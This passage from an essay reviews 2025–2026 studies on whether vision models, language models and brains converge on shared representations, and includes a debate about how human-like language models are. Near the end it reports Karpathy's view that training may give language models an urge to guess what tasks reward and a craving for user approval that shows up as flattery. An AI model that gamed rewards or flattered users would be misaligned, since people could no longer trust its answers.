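Colours come close to this ideal. Language models trained only on text arrange colours roughly as people perceive them, and so does a calculation based on which colours appear together in photographs. But the proof doesn't cover most pictures, which contain details that no caption mentions, or ideas that are hard to photograph, such as a belief in free speech.

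### Does the similarity survive stricter measures?

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that on some measures, networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers look more alike, even when their inputs are unrelated. They also found that networks with more layers tend to get higher similarity scores, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match.

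To correct for both, the team shuffled the captions many times for each of 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how high the scores went by chance. One standard measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities in a set. Its scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 afterwards. For a measure of shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that better models increasingly have the same neighbours for each item, but not the same distances or overall layout.

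In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then questioned the evidence from neighbours. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. In a much larger set, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. When the set grew to 15 million, the overlap between the vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 under similar conditions.

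The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, so vision and language models do share broad categories. Longer captions made the models more similar, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. The team also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones, although better at reasoning, did not continue the earlier trend of becoming more similar to vision models.

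*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues that the overall layout converges too, if we ignore exact distances. The researchers linked all the items in each model into a single network, keeping the total length of the links as short as possible. More capable models had more of these links in common. The trend faded when the researchers also required the links to have similar lengths across models.

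*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies disagree less than they seem to. In its version of You and colleagues' test, about 88% of the links that the models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeats the local measure. The collapse in the larger set is at least partly an effect of scale, since the ten nearest items among 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024. The correction for chance can also remove a real trend. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between model size and alignment into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its direction.

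The similarity in broad categories still holds, but it is still unclear whether the overall layout converges. I find the collapse of similarity in fine detail more informative than Shi and colleagues' explanation suggests. A scale effect explains why the test became harder, but pairs of the same kind did far better on it.

Researchers can also test a representation by changing it and observing the result. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word the direction in a network's activity that most increases the chance of producing that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly lined up these directions between language and vision models. When a rotated direction from a text-only model was added to a vision-language model's representation of one part of an image, the vision-language model reported a different object there. This is stronger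 evidence than a correlation because it shows that the shared structure affects the model's output. But the vision-language model had also learned from text, so the two models were not independent.

### Networks and the visual cortex

Networks that resemble each other might still differ from brains. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) compares brains with versions of DINOv3, a vision network that learns from images without labels or captions. The researchers used recordings of people's brain activity as those people looked at pictures, gave the network the same pictures, and fitted a linear formula to predict the brain activity from the network's activations.

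For the largest network, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after, and reached 0.45 at the best-predicted point in the brain. These numbers are low partly because brain scans are noisy. The network's order of processing also partly matched the brain's. Early layers best predicted early visual areas, while later layers best predicted areas further along, including parts of the prefrontal cortex.

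The network came to resemble sensory areas early in training, but it needed much more data to resemble prefrontal areas. The areas it matched last were those that grow most between infancy and adulthood, though nobody had trained it to follow this order.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding standard in *Only Brains Align with Brains*. They tested 47 vision models against brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos, and used the resemblance between one person's brain and another's as a benchmark. The best models reached or exceeded this benchmark with a linear formula like Raugel's. But models with very different designs and training did about equally well, which suggests that the test was too easy.

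The team therefore added a second requirement. The activity of each visual area resembles that of some other areas more than others, and this pattern is very similar from person to person. A model that works like a particular area should reproduce that area's pattern, but even top-ranked models often didn't. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a model can be useful for predicting brain activity without computing things the way the brain does.

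The Platonic hypothesis also makes a prediction about brains, according to the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025). If larger and more capable models come closer to a shared representation of reality, and brains have that representation too, such models should resemble brains more. Raugel and colleagues found that larger versions of DINOv3 did predict brain activity better, but only slightly.

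### How much of the likeness comes from people?

Language models learn from human writing, so their similarity to us is closer to copying than to convergence or homology. Two language models may also resemble each other only because they learned from much the same text.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested four models and found that concepts on related topics clustered reliably in three, but synonyms with little outward resemblance did so in only one. Words on the same topic often appear together in texts, so the pattern seems to reflect shared statistics more than a shared grasp of meaning.

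Shared architecture can also make networks similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and only 0.612 between trained ones. It concludes that learning makes models more different, and that the remaining similarity comes from their architecture and data. However, a network with random weights may largely pass on its input in scrambled form, so the 0.864 may reflect that the models received the same sentences.

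For evidence about independent minds, we need networks whose training depends less on people. DINOv3 meets this condition in part because it learned without any text, but its images came from sources such as Instagram and street views, where people had decided what to photograph. Raugel and colleagues also trained versions on satellite images, microscope images of cells, or ordinary pictures, using 10 million images for each. The type of image affected every measure of similarity to the brain, and networks trained on pictures of human surroundings scored highest. A visual system on another planet might therefore resemble ours less if its surroundings looked very different.

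The choice of architecture is harder to discount. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build human-like systems and favour designs that run well on available hardware. Both habits could make networks converge even if many other kinds of intelligence are possible. The best-supported cases of convergence without human data are therefore fairly basic, such as edge detection and the stable states of Sussillo and Barak's networks.

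### Does the same data produce the same mind?

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the idea that human minds occupy a tiny part of mind space, draws the much stronger conclusion that language models are "extremely human, not alien at all". In an online debate, he argued that brains and language models acquire very similar internal functions because they learn from basically the same data, with similar objectives and similar approximations to ideal reasoning. He added that physics allows only a narrow range of efficient solutions, and that language models share our cognitive biases.

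One critic replied that this argument would also apply to a system that works nothing like a human mind. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could learn from the same data with the same objective, but it would do so by weighting every program that fits the data by the universal prior. The critic said we have to look inside two systems to show that they have the same internal design.

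Cannell answered that such a predictor would simulate whole worlds, including the human brains in them. The critic pointed out that people don't predict each other this way, and that a system isn't human-like just because it contains a simulated human. I think the critic is right that a system's data and objective don't determine its design. But brains and real networks have limited time and energy, so the example doesn't refute Cannell's claim about efficient solutions. The comparison between pictures and captions is better evidence against that claim, because even capable networks organise fine details quite differently when they learn from different kinds of data.

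Another critic asked about aliens brought to Earth as children and raised on human television and the internet. If shared data makes language models human, it should make these aliens at least as human. Cannell accepted that they would mostly become earthlings in alien bodies, provided their brains were roughly similar to ours. He expected aliens with a culture of their own to be more alien than language models.

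This answer is plausible, but it makes the likeness depend on learning from humans. Cannell himself describes language models as distillations of human minds, because training a network on another network's output partly clones that other network. The more accurate this description is, the less we can learn from language models about minds that never encountered humans.

### Concepts and motives

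Even if two systems represented the world identically, their motives could differ. Cannell agrees, noting that two ideal agents with the same model of the world but different reward functions could end up killing each other. He expects language models to absorb some human values, since human writing contains plans and moral judgements, but he doesn't think this guarantees that they will behave well.

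The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy puts more weight on the differences. In *The space of minds* (2025), he argues that animal intelligence occupies a small region of the space of possible minds, and that language models lie elsewhere because different pressures shaped them. Evolution gave animals a drive to keep their bodies alive, along with fear, anger, disgust and a concern with status. It also made them devote much of their brains to dealing with allies and rivals. Language models first learn to imitate text. Developers then reward them for completing tasks, and increasingly select versions that keep users coming back.

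Karpathy expects these pressures to produce an urge to guess what a task rewards and a craving for users' approval, which would show up as flattery. He thinks they also explain why a model's abilities are so uneven. An animal that fails at one important task may die, while a model that miscounts the letters in a word survives. He infers this from how developers train models, not from measurements of the models' drives. He also grants that language models remain partly rooted in animal intelligence, because they learn from what humans have made.

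The comparisons of representations tested whether networks group pictures or words in similar ways, and whether the groupings affect what the networks produce. None of them measured motives, so they don't show how human-like a network's motives are. A network can have human-like representations without human-like motives. DINOv3 resembles the human visual system in several respects, but nothing in its training gave it hunger, fear or a wish for company.

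This is what we should expect if Byrnes is right to separate the brain's learning subsystem from the steering subsystem that supplies its drives. Artificial networks have a counterpart to the learning subsystem, but their nearest equivalent to the steering subsystem is the training objective, which their developers choose. A language model can write convincingly about jealousy because people have described it many times, so its words are weak evidence that jealousy would arise in a mind without human ancestors or human text. A network that learned only by keeping a simulated body alive would be a better test. If it began to interrupt whatever it was doing at signs of danger, we would have some independent evidence that a state like fear tends to recur across minds.
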